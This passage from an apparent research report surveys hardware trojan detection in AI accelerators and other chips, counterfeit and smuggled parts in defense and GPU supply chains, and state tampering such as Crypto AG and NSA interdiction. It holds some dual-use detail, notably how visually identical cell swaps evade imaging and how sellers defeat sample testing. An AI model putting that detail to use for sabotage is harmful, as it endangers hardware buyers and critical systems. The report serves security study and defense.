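Engineers can also use formal verification, which replaces test runs with mathematical proof. An engineer writes a property, such as "the privilege bit becomes 1 only after an interrupt or a system call", and a program tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. If the property is false, the program can often produce a sequence of inputs that breaks it. A 64-bit trigger gives a trojan no extra protection against this method, because the proof has to cover rare inputs as well as common ones.

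Choosing which properties to prove is difficult, because a proof about the privilege bit does not show whether the design contains a trojan that leaks a key. Hasan and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally worked out by hand what needs protection, and that the list is longer for an accelerator because it includes the model's weights and intermediate results. Proofs also become much harder as the circuit grows, so engineers often prove properties of one block at a time. Even a complete proof would cover only the design files, not changes made at the foundry.

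Software can also search a design for circuits that resemble known trojans. Cadence, which makes chip design software, organized a trojan detection contest at the ICCAD 2025 conference. Contestants received 60 designs as lists of connected gates. Forty each contained one of ten types of trojan, and 20 were clean. Contestants had to identify the designs with trojans and mark the trojans' gates. They could practice on 30 designs with the answers supplied.

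On average, 86% of the gates marked by the top five teams belonged to a trojan, and the teams found 92% of the trojans' gates. However, they classified only 70% of the clean designs correctly.

In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) got better results on the same designs with simple handwritten rules, usually one for each type of trojan. One rule looks for a chain of storage elements that feeds back into itself and mixes its last few bits with other data, which is how one of the trojans leaks a key. The rules flagged all 40 designs with trojans and cleared 19 of the 20 clean ones, in less than a minute in total. For comparison, the researchers also trained a small language model on the practice designs, but only about a fifth of the gates it marked belonged to a trojan.

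The rules worked so well largely because their writers knew what to look for. The contest had published all ten types of trojan, but an attacker could invent another. The contest had also revealed which of the 60 designs had trojans, although Nader Tehrani and colleagues used only the practice designs to set the rules' thresholds.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in a contest where two-thirds of the designs have trojans. If only one design in 1,000 had a trojan, a program that caught every trojan but had the rules' false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 50 false alarms for each real trojan. At the top teams' rate of 30%, it would raise about 300.

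### Language models as detectors

Converting source code into gates removes most of the names and comments that help a reader understand it. Language models can read the source code directly, and some have scored very well in tests. TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate* describes PEARL, a University of Missouri system that asks general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 to find trojans and explain their reasoning. PEARL's correct answers were on designs from public collections, which the models may have seen in training.

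Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, used a language model trained on chip code to turn each design into a list of numbers, and then trained a second program to classify the lists. They report an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. F1 is defined as

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged designs that really have trojans, and R is the share of designs with trojans that the detector flags. About 80% of the designs in the dataset had trojans, so a program that flagged everything would have P = 0.8 and R = 1, and would score 0.89 without examining a single line. GPT-4.1 had also written all the trojans, and the detector may have learned to recognize its style. A more useful result is that the system can often point to the suspicious lines, which a person can then check.

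Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar trojans. In tests reported in *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), detectors of a common type missed up to 68.75% of newly written trojans. An earlier version of one detector caught none of the hardest ones, and an improved version caught 60%.

The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in PEARL and would probably do better on trojans that nobody has described before, but they would still need access to the design. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that no one has yet developed language model tools for securing packages that contain several dies, such as AI accelerators. Current tools don't account for the connections between dies or for dies coming from different companies.

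Design-level detectors also missed the backdoor that Amgain and colleagues split between a language model and a chip, although the researchers did not try physical measurements.

### Do benchmark trojans resemble real ones?

Most of these detectors use Trust-Hub, a public collection of trojans for research. Eight of the ten trojan types in the ICCAD contest came from it, and PEARL's developers used it too. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) examined 83 of its trojans and concluded that only three would work as real trojans.

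To pass, a trojan had to behave as described, do something malicious that an attacker could control, stay hidden during design and testing, and survive the conversion from source code into gates.

One trojan that failed was meant to leak an encryption key after the chip receives four particular inputs in order. It works in a simulation of the source code, but once the code is converted into gates, the trigger is always on. The altered design also comes with five extra files and an extra output that the customer would have to connect for the attack to work. Several other trojans have triggers that apparently no input can activate. Others have triggers that count only to 15, so ordinary tests could set them off by accident.

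Krieg applied strict standards, counting a mixture of tabs and spaces as evidence against a trojan's ability to hide. Several trojans in a serial port failed only because the original design could not send data. Even so, the problems are serious enough to raise or lower published detection rates. An extra output makes a trojan easier to find than a real one would be, and a trigger that can't fire makes a trojan impossible to find by testing.

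Newer collections can fix these faults, but they cannot show what real attackers do. Krieg wrote in 2023 that no one had reported a real hardware trojan attack, so the field had to rely on assumptions. A detector's score therefore measures how well it finds the trojans that researchers imagine. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes making testing more realistic by not telling the detector's developers whether a design contains a trojan.

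### Measuring power and timing

A trojan's gates use power when they switch, and its wires slow the signals they connect to. An inspector can therefore look for a trojan by comparing a suspect chip's power use and signal delays with those of a clean chip, sometimes without activating the trojan.

The trojan's effect has to stand out from measurement errors and from normal differences between chips. Averaging 10,000 readings makes random errors about 100 times smaller, but it doesn't reduce the differences that come from manufacturing. The power use of two good chips can easily differ by several percent.

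A Blackwell GPU can draw about 1,000 watts. A trojan of 1,000 transistors would draw about five microwatts if it used power in proportion to its transistor count, while two clean GPUs might differ by tens of watts. Measuring the whole chip's power would therefore be almost useless for detecting a small trojan.

Inspectors can improve their chances of finding a trojan by keeping most of the chip idle, measuring one small area at a time, or comparing identical circuits on the same chip. Comparison seems well suited to accelerators, which have thousands of identical multiply-and-add units, but it won't reveal a trojan in the unit's design, because every copy will have it.

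*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* describes a more active method, in which the inspector deliberately ages the chip and runs it too fast until it makes errors, then compares the pattern of errors with that of a simulated clean chip. The method worked on public benchmark trojans, but only in simulation.

The smallest trojans would be the hardest to detect by measurement. The A2 trojan's power use was too small to distinguish from normal variation, even on a chip far smaller than a GPU. Measurement is more promising for large or constantly active trojans in simple chips, such as bank card chips. No public trial appears to have tested it on a chip as large as a modern AI accelerator.

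### Photographing four generations of chips

A photograph of a chip can reveal a trojan that never activates and uses no measurable power. In the best-documented trial, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) assumed that the design was clean and that any tampering happened during manufacturing or transport, so the inspectors could trust the layout file and look for places where the chip differed from it.

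The researchers used four chips that a team member had designed during a PhD. Foundries had made them with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer technology. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the finished chips could not be altered, so a "red team" changed the layout files instead. An inspector comparing a chip with its layout file would see the same mismatch either way.

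Chips like these consist mainly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. For each chip, the red team created ten mismatches between the chip and its layout. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the layout showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different working cell from the one in the layout. Across all the chips, the 40 changes affected about one cell in 85,000.

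The "blue team" did not know where the changes were. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software matched the pictures with the layout, searched filler areas for vias (the small metal contacts that connect layers of a chip), and compared each working cell with another that was supposed to be the same type.

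| Technology | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, so about one alarm in 15 was real. This is a good result for chips of this size, because a person can check a few hundred suspicious cells. The added cells, which give an attacker more freedom, were easier to find than the replacements.

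All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip, which also had most of the false alarms. False alarms did not rise steadily from older to newer chips, since the oldest chip had more than the next two. But dirt becomes a bigger problem as circuits shrink. Ruhr University Bochum notes that a hair or a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip.

Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to large chips if the pictures are good enough. It would have to become much faster to be used on an AI accelerator. Photographing slightly less than one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip took 36 hours. Each of the two main dies in a Blackwell GPU is about 800 square millimeters, so photographing one at the same speed would take a single microscope almost three and a half years. The smaller features would also require sharper pictures.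 At the same error rate, checking a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms.

An inspector could use several faster microscopes, or photograph only the most sensitive circuits and accept the risk of missing a trojan somewhere else.

### Cells that look the same

The trial did not show whether the three misses were caused by the pictures or by the cells themselves. Better microscopes would help only in the first case. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out which was the cause.

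Their software reduces each cell to the positions of its vias. To learn what a type of cell should look like, it combines up to 50 examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, so that dust on one example has little effect. It then calculates how similar two types are:

similarity = matching vias / all vias in both cells

For example, two cells with 16 vias in total, 12 of which match, have a similarity of 0.75. A cell is suspicious if it fits another type clearly better than the type in the layout.

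This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometer chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometer chip. They rose slightly on the 40-nanometer chip, from 11 to 16. They jumped from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometer chip, because the software misclassified bright flaws in the pictures as vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

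However, the red team had chosen its replacements at random, which a careful attacker would not do. Some cells with different functions have exactly the same pattern of vias, so even perfect pictures of the vias would not reveal a swap between them. There were five such pairs in the 28-nanometer library of cells, one each in the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries, and none in the 65-nanometer library. The cells in most of these pairs do opposite things. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

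Dorschel and colleagues designed a trojan that disables the privilege checks in a small open-source processor. The 28-nanometer version required swapping only two cells. They did not manufacture it. The trojan has no trigger, so testing whether the privilege checks work would expose it. A version with a rare trigger would need many more swaps.

A chip's designer can prevent this attack by not using the easily confused cells. Avoiding all nine types involved in the 28-nanometer pairs increased the processor's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer look like any other cell on the chip.

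Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as chips shrink further. On average, different cells were more alike at 28 nanometers than at the three larger sizes, which had nearly the same average similarity. The prediction is tentative because it rests on only one library at 28 nanometers. Current AI accelerators use technology several generations newer, and there appears to be no comparable public trial on it.

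Pictures of the lowest layer also leave out most of the wiring, so they would probably not show the swapped wires in Heidary and Joardar's aging attack. Detecting a dopant trojan would require the more demanding imaging that Sugawara and colleagues used.

### What to compare a chip with

Most of these methods need a golden reference. If someone altered the masks, only the layout file can serve as the reference. A cloud company that buys finished GPUs is unlikely to get that file from the designer.

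Even a designer who has the layout cannot rely on it as a clean reference if the trojan came from third-party IP or a corrupted EDA tool. A company that licenses a design has probably never seen a clean version.

Inspectors can sometimes make their own reference. They measure the power use and timing of a few chips, then open those chips and photograph them. If the pictures match the layout, the measurements become the standard for the unopened chips. Only a few chips have to be opened, but if a trojan doesn't show up in the pictures, its effects become part of the standard, and other chips with the same trojan can pass.

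A chip can also serve partly as its own reference, because an attacker is unlikely to have replaced most cells of the same type. The imaging trials relied on comparing such cells with one another.

### How many chips to open

Opening a chip for inspection destroys it, so a buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose that someone has altered a share f of the chips and that the inspectors always recognize an altered one. The chance of finding at least one in n random samples is

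1 − (1 − f)^n

If every chip has the trojan, one sample is enough. For a 95% chance of getting at least one chip with the trojan, the buyer needs 299 samples if 1% of the chips have it, and about 3,000 if 0.1% do. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 3,000 accelerators would cost $90 million, not including the microscopes.

The formula gives too few samples when inspectors can miss a trojan. If they overlook half of the altered chips at random, they need about twice as many samples. But if the trojan swaps one cell for another that looks identical, inspectors will miss it on every chip, and opening more chips won't help.

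Sampling works best against attacks that affect the most chips. If the trojan is in a mask, a designer who opens a single chip has a chance of finding it. To affect only a few chips, an attacker at the foundry would have to make extra masks and use them on selected wafers without anyone noticing. It may be easier to make a few altered chips separately and swap them in later.

Sampling is unlikely to catch an attacker who swaps in a trojaned chip for a single target. If one chip in a shipment of 100,000 has a trojan, inspectors who open 100 have a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, they would have to open 95,000, destroying them in the process. If the swap happens after the inspection, sampling can't detect it.

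Catching a single altered chip requires a way to examine every chip without damaging it. X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images of a chip's circuits, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, this has so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-rays. Infrared light can also pass through silicon and requires much simpler equipment, but the images are less sharp. They might reveal a substituted die, but probably not a single swapped cell.

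## Counterfeit parts in military and AI supply chains

Anyone who wants to slip an altered chip into a shipment has to get it past the buyer. Counterfeiters regularly get fake parts past buyers without a foundry, and often without knowing much about chips. Their sales have left far more public evidence than hardware trojans have. Most counterfeiters seem to want only money, but a common argument is that a saboteur could use the same routes. The evidence supports this argument better for old weapons than for new AI accelerators.

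### How counterfeiters make parts, and how the parts fail

Recycled parts come from discarded electronics. *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2012), the record of a November 2011 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, describes the usual process. Workers in the Chinese city of Shantou burn chips off old circuit boards, wash them, sometimes in a river, and dry them on the sidewalk. They sand off the old markings, recoat the top to hide the scratches, and print a new part number and date. The chip may work perfectly when it arrives, but heat or sanding may have damaged it, and nobody knows how much of its life is left. The chipmaker Xilinx told the committee that such damage can stay hidden "for an undetermined amount of time".

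A relabeled part carries the markings of a better one. It can be new or used, and many recycled parts are also relabeled. One trader near Shantou admitted to Business Week that his employees sold used commercial chips as military ones, which have to work at extreme temperatures. A commercial chip sold this way could pass a test at room temperature and then fail in a cold aircraft.

Cloners build their own copies of a product, using stolen files or taking apart a genuine one to see how it was made. Tom's Hardware describes fake G.Skill and V-Color memory modules on Chinese marketplaces that use the same circuit boards and heat spreaders as the originals. Copying a board is fairly cheap, but copying an advanced chip would require a foundry. Clones can have faults the original didn't, because cloners usually don't repeat the original maker's testing. They are also the counterfeits most relevant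 to trojans, since someone who makes new circuitry can add a trojan to it.

Overproduction happens when a contract factory makes more parts than its customer ordered and sells the extras itself. These parts may be as good as the official ones, unless the factory skipped the final tests. Outsiders can't easily tell overproduction from cloning. Akhoundov mentions in *2025 Annual Report* that the connector maker Omnetics learned of Chinese distributors offering more of its product than it had made. The extra connectors could have been overproduced or cloned, or the sellers may have advertised stock they did not have.

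Out-of-specification parts failed the maker's tests, and someone sold them instead of destroying them. They might run too slowly, use too much power or make errors only when hot. The buyer doesn't know what is wrong with them, though the maker does.

A rising failure rate can be the first sign of counterfeit chips. In 2010, the defense contractor L-3 Communications noticed that the failure rate of a memory chip in its aircraft displays had risen from 8.5% to 27%. It sent samples to a laboratory, which found that someone had recoated the chips. L-3 had already installed parts from the suspect lot in more than 500 displays, which show pilots engine status and warning messages.

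L-3's distributor had tested 18 of these chips and found them authentic, but the Chinese supplier had chosen the samples. The supplier then sold more than 10,000 others. Some counterfeiters splice genuine parts into the beginning, middle and end of a reel, where they know buyers take samples. The usual sampling calculations assume that the buyer picks at random, so testing more samples may not help if the seller picks them.

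### Why old weapons are exposed

A chip may be in production for 18 months, while the weapon that uses it stays in service for 18 years or longer. Military demand is often too small to keep a production line open. When a chip in an old radar fails, the manufacturer and its authorized distributors may have no spares left, so the military or its contractors turn to brokers, who trade in surplus parts. Some brokers run good test laboratories, but Senator John McCain described others as conduits "with a phone and a desk".

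Every resale makes a part's origin harder to trace. The committee traced transistors in the night vision system of a Navy SH-60B helicopter back to Huajie Electronics in Shenzhen. Huajie sold them to a British distributor, which sold them to a company in California, which sold them to one in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts company sent them to a recycler as scrap, along with 72 pounds of other surplus. The recycler thought the packaging looked original and sold the transistors as new to a Raytheon subcontractor in Texas, which built them into filters for the system.

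The recycler also offered parts from the same lot to two other customers, and both rejected them. A laboratory working for one of these customers identified the parts as suspected counterfeits, but the recycler did not tell the Texas company. Fairchild, whose name was on the transistors, later said it had not made them. Raytheon learned of the problem only from the committee.

Buying parts that are still in production reduces the risk of counterfeits but doesn't remove it. In 2025, about 60% of the parts reported to ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect electronics, were obsolete, but 36% were still in production.

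### What the counts measure

The largest set of cases comes from the Senate inquiry. Committee staff asked several big defense contractors, and some laboratories that test parts for them, which suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The answers covered about 1,800 cases and more than a million parts, from over 650 suppliers. Staff then traced more than 100 cases back through the supply chain, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) concluded that more than 70% of the suspect parts in them came from China. The United Kingdom and Canada came next, partly because companies there had resold Chinese parts.

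These figures are good evidence that counterfeits had spread widely, but the committee did not ask every contractor, and it selected the cases it traced. Contractors could report only the counterfeits they had noticed, and most had told nobody else about them. The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), which exists to share such warnings, received only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010 combined. Even if every report had concerned one of the committee's cases, 85% of the cases would have been missing from GIDEP.

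*Counterfeit Parts*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that defense agencies and contractors were submitting fewer reports to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), and that problems with how the program worked limited its value as an early warning system.

ERAI's *2024 Annual Report* (Akhoundov) counted 1,055 suspected counterfeit or nonconforming parts in 2024, the most since 2015. The count fell 29.1% to 748 in 2025, mostly because the 2024 figure included a batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in May. Without that batch, the drop would have been 7.4%. About 69% of the 2025 parts were suspected counterfeits, and the rest simply failed to meet their specifications. Each entry seems to represent a part number rather than a single chip, so ERAI's 748 is not comparable with the Senate's figure of a million.

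ERAI's figures mostly cover the open market. Independent distributors and test laboratories supplied 80% of the 2025 reports, component makers 4%, and equipment makers less than 1%. If nobody tests a counterfeit before installing it, it will probably never appear in the data.

Electrical tests also miss many counterfeits. Of the suspected counterfeits reported in 2025, 24% had passed an electrical test, 12% had failed one, and most of the rest had no electrical result on record. Two-thirds of those with a pass or fail on record had therefore passed, and Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher because companies often leave out of their reports the tests that parts passed.

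For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), GAO investigators set up a fictitious company, joined two online trading platforms and bought 16 military-grade parts, none of which were legitimate. All 16 came from vendors in China. On one part, a solvent revealed another manufacturer's name and part number under the printing.

GAO's 16 purchases show how easily a careless buyer could get a counterfeit, but GAO warns that its sample can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. No honest seller could have filled nine of the orders, because four used invented part numbers and five asked for parts made after production had ended. Only the other seven resembled normal purchases, and GAO chose from the vendors with the lowest prices.

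None of these sources gives the share of parts in use that are counterfeit. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = counterfeits × share tested × share recognized × share reported

If buyers test 10% of the counterfeits they receive, recognize 75% of those, and report 15% of the ones they recognize, the records will contain about 1.1% of all the counterfeits. If the share they report doubles, the count will double even if the number of counterfeits hasn't changed. The same problem affects a Commerce Department survey of 387 organizations, in which reported incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to 9,356 in 2008. Counterfeiting may have grown that fast, or companies may have started checking for it more carefully.

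Reported cases are more useful for learning which parts counterfeiters choose and how the parts travel. In 2025, the most frequently reported type of part was programmable logic, which includes FPGAs, and the most frequently reported brand was Xilinx, an FPGA maker.

### Onur Aksoy's Cisco equipment

Counterfeiters also sell whole devices. Onur Aksoy of Florida sold fake Cisco networking equipment through at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024) describes how the business worked.

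Aksoy's suppliers in China and Hong Kong altered older, cheaper devices, some of which previous owners had thrown away, to look like new, expensive Cisco models. They often added pirated Cisco software and unreliable components, some of which bypassed Cisco's checks for a valid software license and genuine hardware. The suppliers then added fake labels, manuals and sealed boxes. Aksoy imported tens of thousands of these devices and took in more than $100 million.

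Between 2014 and 2019, Cisco sent Aksoy seven letters demanding that the sales stop. Aksoy had a lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents. US customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022. Aksoy sent customs false paperwork under the name "Dave Durden" and used fake delivery addresses in Ohio, while the suppliers split shipments into smaller parcels. In July 2021, agents searched Aksoy's warehouse and seized 1,156 devices with a retail value of more than $7 million.

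Many of the devices failed or never worked, and some damaged their owners' networks. Customers included hospitals and schools. Investigators also found the devices in classified information systems and in flight simulators for the Air Force's F-15 and the Navy's P-8. Others were in systems supporting the F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and the B-52 bomber.

Aksoy pleaded guilty on June 5, 2023, and agreed to pay Cisco $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison*.

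The added components are the most worrying part of the case. Someone opened the devices, changed the hardware and defeated an authenticity check, and the altered devices ended up in classified systems. The motive was apparently to sell old equipment at a higher price. The Justice Department describes malfunctions but no spying.

### Fake and relabeled AI hardware

Reports to ERAI fell in 2025 although worldwide chip sales rose by about 26%. Akhoundov suggests this is partly because high-end AI components, which accounted for about 35% of the growth, are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and tightly regulated. It probably also helps that a buyer who installs a data-center GPU soon finds out whether it can run a model. Super Micro, which makes AI servers, was among ERAI's newly reported brands that year, but the report gives no details of the part.

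No case of a fake data-center accelerator appears to have been publicly confirmed. The closest is a suspicion raised in *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, where a participant noticed stickers on two H100 cards that did not seem to belong on factory-sealed products. The cards reported the correct device number and otherwise looked fine. Another participant recommended attestation, in which a GPU uses a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity. Attestation can show that the chip is a genuine H100, but not that the card is new. It also would not reveal a trojan inserted at the foundry, because the chip would still be genuine.

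Fakes are much easier to find among consumer graphics cards, which many people also use to run AI models. In 2025, a repair technician received four RTX 4090 cards and found that three were fake. Tom's Hardware explains that the main chip of NVIDIA's previous generation is similar enough for criminals to modify an old card and pass it off as a 4090. In 2026, TechSpot reported on a card with almost no real parts, on which the counterfeiter had glued fake ones to fill the empty space.

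Memory chips are counterfeited too. In May 2026, a Japanese user cut open the chips on a laptop memory module and found plain plastic, Tom's Hardware reported. The module had a Samsung sticker, but the fake chips imitated those of SK Hynix. Anyone can buy and plug in an ordinary memory module like this one. High-bandwidth memory is harder to counterfeit because it is already inside the accelerator's package when the customer buys it.

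The more realistic risk with data-center GPUs is a genuine chip with an unknown history. US export rules have barred H100 sales to China since 2022, but the chips still get there. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that around a dozen small companies offer to repair them. One of these firms services up to 500 NVIDIA chips a month and has a test area with 256 servers, according to The Decoder. Many of the GPUs have been running nonstop for years. If an owner resells one after a repair, the next buyer may have no reliable way to learn how worn it is or what the repairer replaced, and the GPU counts as counterfeit if the seller calls it new.

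Smugglers also change labels, but unlike most counterfeiters, they do it to make valuable hardware look ordinary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texas businessman pleaded guilty in October 2025. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. According to a related complaint, workers in US warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with ones bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts.

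Another group allegedly built fake servers to show to inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting Super Micro servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the real servers had already gone when Super Micro came to audit them, so the group put thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse. Prosecutors also say that before a later government inspection, surveillance cameras recorded a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and another man using a hair dryer to remove and attach serial number stickers.

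Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, another of the three, denies the charges.

The case is about export law, and the replicas were for display, not for sale. But it also gives a good reason not to trust serial number stickers, since anyone with a hair dryer and a few hours in a warehouse can move them from one machine to another.

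### Could a saboteur use the same channels?

A supply channel open to fraud is also open to sabotage, at least as a means of delivery. Counterfeit parts have reached helicopters, missile computers and classified networks, and their owners often found out years later. A sabotaged part with a convincing label could have reached the same systems.

Making a chip with a trojan would be much harder than counterfeiting one. A counterfeiter can relabel an existing chip with sandpaper and a printer, but a trojan requires a working chip with extra circuitry, which usually takes a designer and a foundry. An old, simple chip would be easier to imitate than a modern one. Adding a component to a circuit board would be easier still, and Aksoy's suppliers did that routinely.

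Counterfeiters can also tolerate more failures than a spy can. Thomas Sharpe, a parts distributor who visited Shenzhen in 2008, heard that local buyers knew up to 15% of counterfeits might not work but accepted them because they cost 70% less. A spy's chip has to work for years without attracting attention, and a high failure rate can lead to an investigation, as it did with L-3's displays. But a worn-out recycled chip might be enough for a saboteur who only wants equipment to break down, and investigators would probably blame ordinary fraud.

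A saboteur also has to get an altered part to the right buyer. If one buyer in 1,000 is the target, the saboteur has to sell about 1,000 altered parts to expect to reach it once, and any of the other 999 buyers might send theirs to a laboratory. Obsolete military parts make targeting easier because a vendor can guess from the part number what kind of customer is asking. One of the chips that GAO ordered is used in at least 41 US weapon systems, and another in at least 63. GAO's fictitious company received replies from 396 vendors, so a saboteur posing as a vendor would probably see many requests.

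Checks for counterfeits would only partly protect against sabotaged chips. Inspectors look for sanding marks, mismatched dates and the wrong metal in a chip's leads, and a saboteur with newly made parts could avoid all of these. Opening the package and comparing the die with a genuine one might reveal a crude substitute, but not a small trojan.

Counterfeit or tampered AI accelerators mainly threaten buyers who go outside official sales routes. Large cloud companies generally get their GPUs from NVIDIA or established server makers, so a broker with a few suspicious cards would struggle to sell to them. A small company looking for a cheap H100 is more exposed, as are Chinese companies that depend on smuggled GPUs and unofficial repairs. A saboteur could attack these buyers without access to a foundry. For example, a repairer who has a card for hours could replace a component or try to change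 the firmware before returning it.

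## Confirmed and alleged tampering with hardware in use

Spy agencies have tampered with hardware on a large scale, and there is good evidence for three of their operations: the rigged cipher machines of Crypto AG, the NSA's interception of network equipment, and the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024. In each case, the agency altered the product at the vendor or during delivery, not inside a foundry. The evidence for the best-known allegations about tampered chips and circuit boards is much weaker.

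### The cipher machines of Crypto AG

The Swede Boris Hagelin founded Crypto AG in the Swiss town of Zug in 1952, according to Swissinfo. The company made encryption machines for governments. Space War's *Swiss spies benefitted from secret CIA encryption firm* reports that it supplied about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company, then rigged its machines so that the agencies could easily read customers' messages.

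A cipher machine typically turns a secret key into a long stream of seemingly random digits and combines the stream with the message. The receiver's machine produces the same stream from the same key and removes it. A weakness in the design can leave so few possible streams that an eavesdropper who knows about it can try them all, as in Becker and colleagues' weakened random number generator. Both machines still encrypt and decrypt messages correctly, so the customer notices nothing. Crypto AG's owners controlled the design, so they did not need to deceive a foundry.

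Owning the company also let the agencies choose whom to spy on. The Washington Post reported that Crypto AG sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. Swissinfo describes a special manual, produced for US intelligence, that gave some customers of an early model, the CD-52, settings that were easy to break. The hardware in those customers' machines did not need to be altered.

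Crypto AG denied such rumors for decades. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, although he apparently knew nothing about the company's secret owners. The full story came out in February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF of Germany and SRF of Switzerland reported on a classified CIA history of the operation. According to that history, roughly 40% of the foreign communications that US codebreakers read in the 1980s came from Crypto machines.

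After a nine-month investigation, a Swiss parliamentary committee found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that the CIA was behind Crypto AG and had later worked with the Americans to gather information abroad, as Swissinfo reports. In its report (Swiss Parliament, 2021), the committee also criticized the defense ministry, which told the government about the case in November 2019 but failed to see that it called for political action. Crypto AG's owners had already liquidated the company in 2018.

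### Network equipment opened in transit

The NSA has also altered products from companies it did not own. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes the process. (SIGINT means signals intelligence.) The agency and its partners intercept a shipment of servers or routers on its way to a target and take it to a secret location. Staff of the NSA's hacking unit then install a "beacon", repack the device and send it on. Once the device is running, the beacon contacts the NSA and gives it access.

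One of these devices went to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, for use in the country's internet backbone. Its beacon made contact after several months. The NSA then discovered that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone and began to collect records of who was calling whom and from where. It used those records to gain access to other mobile networks in the region.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014 from files that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It is strong evidence because an NSA manager wrote it for colleagues and included photographs of staff opening a Cisco box. But it is also an internal success story, so its claim that such operations are among the hacking unit's most productive may be exaggerated.

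The article does not say whether the beacons were software or extra parts. One photograph shows a "load station", which suggests that staff loaded altered firmware. The NSA could do both. In December 2013, Der Spiegel published pages from an NSA catalog that offered firmware implants for routers and small circuits that plug into a server's test connector.

Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained personally to President Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to decoy addresses, according to *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015). An interceptor who sees only the shipping label then can't tell which box is worth opening. Decoy addresses won't help against an interceptor who can read the vendor's order records, and the NSA is skilled at gaining access to such records.

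### The exploding pagers

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded at almost the same moment in Lebanon and Syria. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands.

Reuters reported that the attackers had hidden explosives inside the pagers' battery packs, and that Hezbollah had put some through airport scanners and found nothing. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that BAC Consulting in Budapest had made them under license. The Hungarian government said that BAC was only a trading intermediary and had no factory in the country.

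Israel did not comment at first, but in November 2024 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged approving the operation. The following month, two former Israeli agents told the US broadcaster CBS that their service had used front companies to sell Hezbollah the pagers and had started selling the group booby-trapped radios about ten years earlier. The radios carried the name of Icom, a Japanese company that had stopped making that model years before and suspected they were counterfeit.

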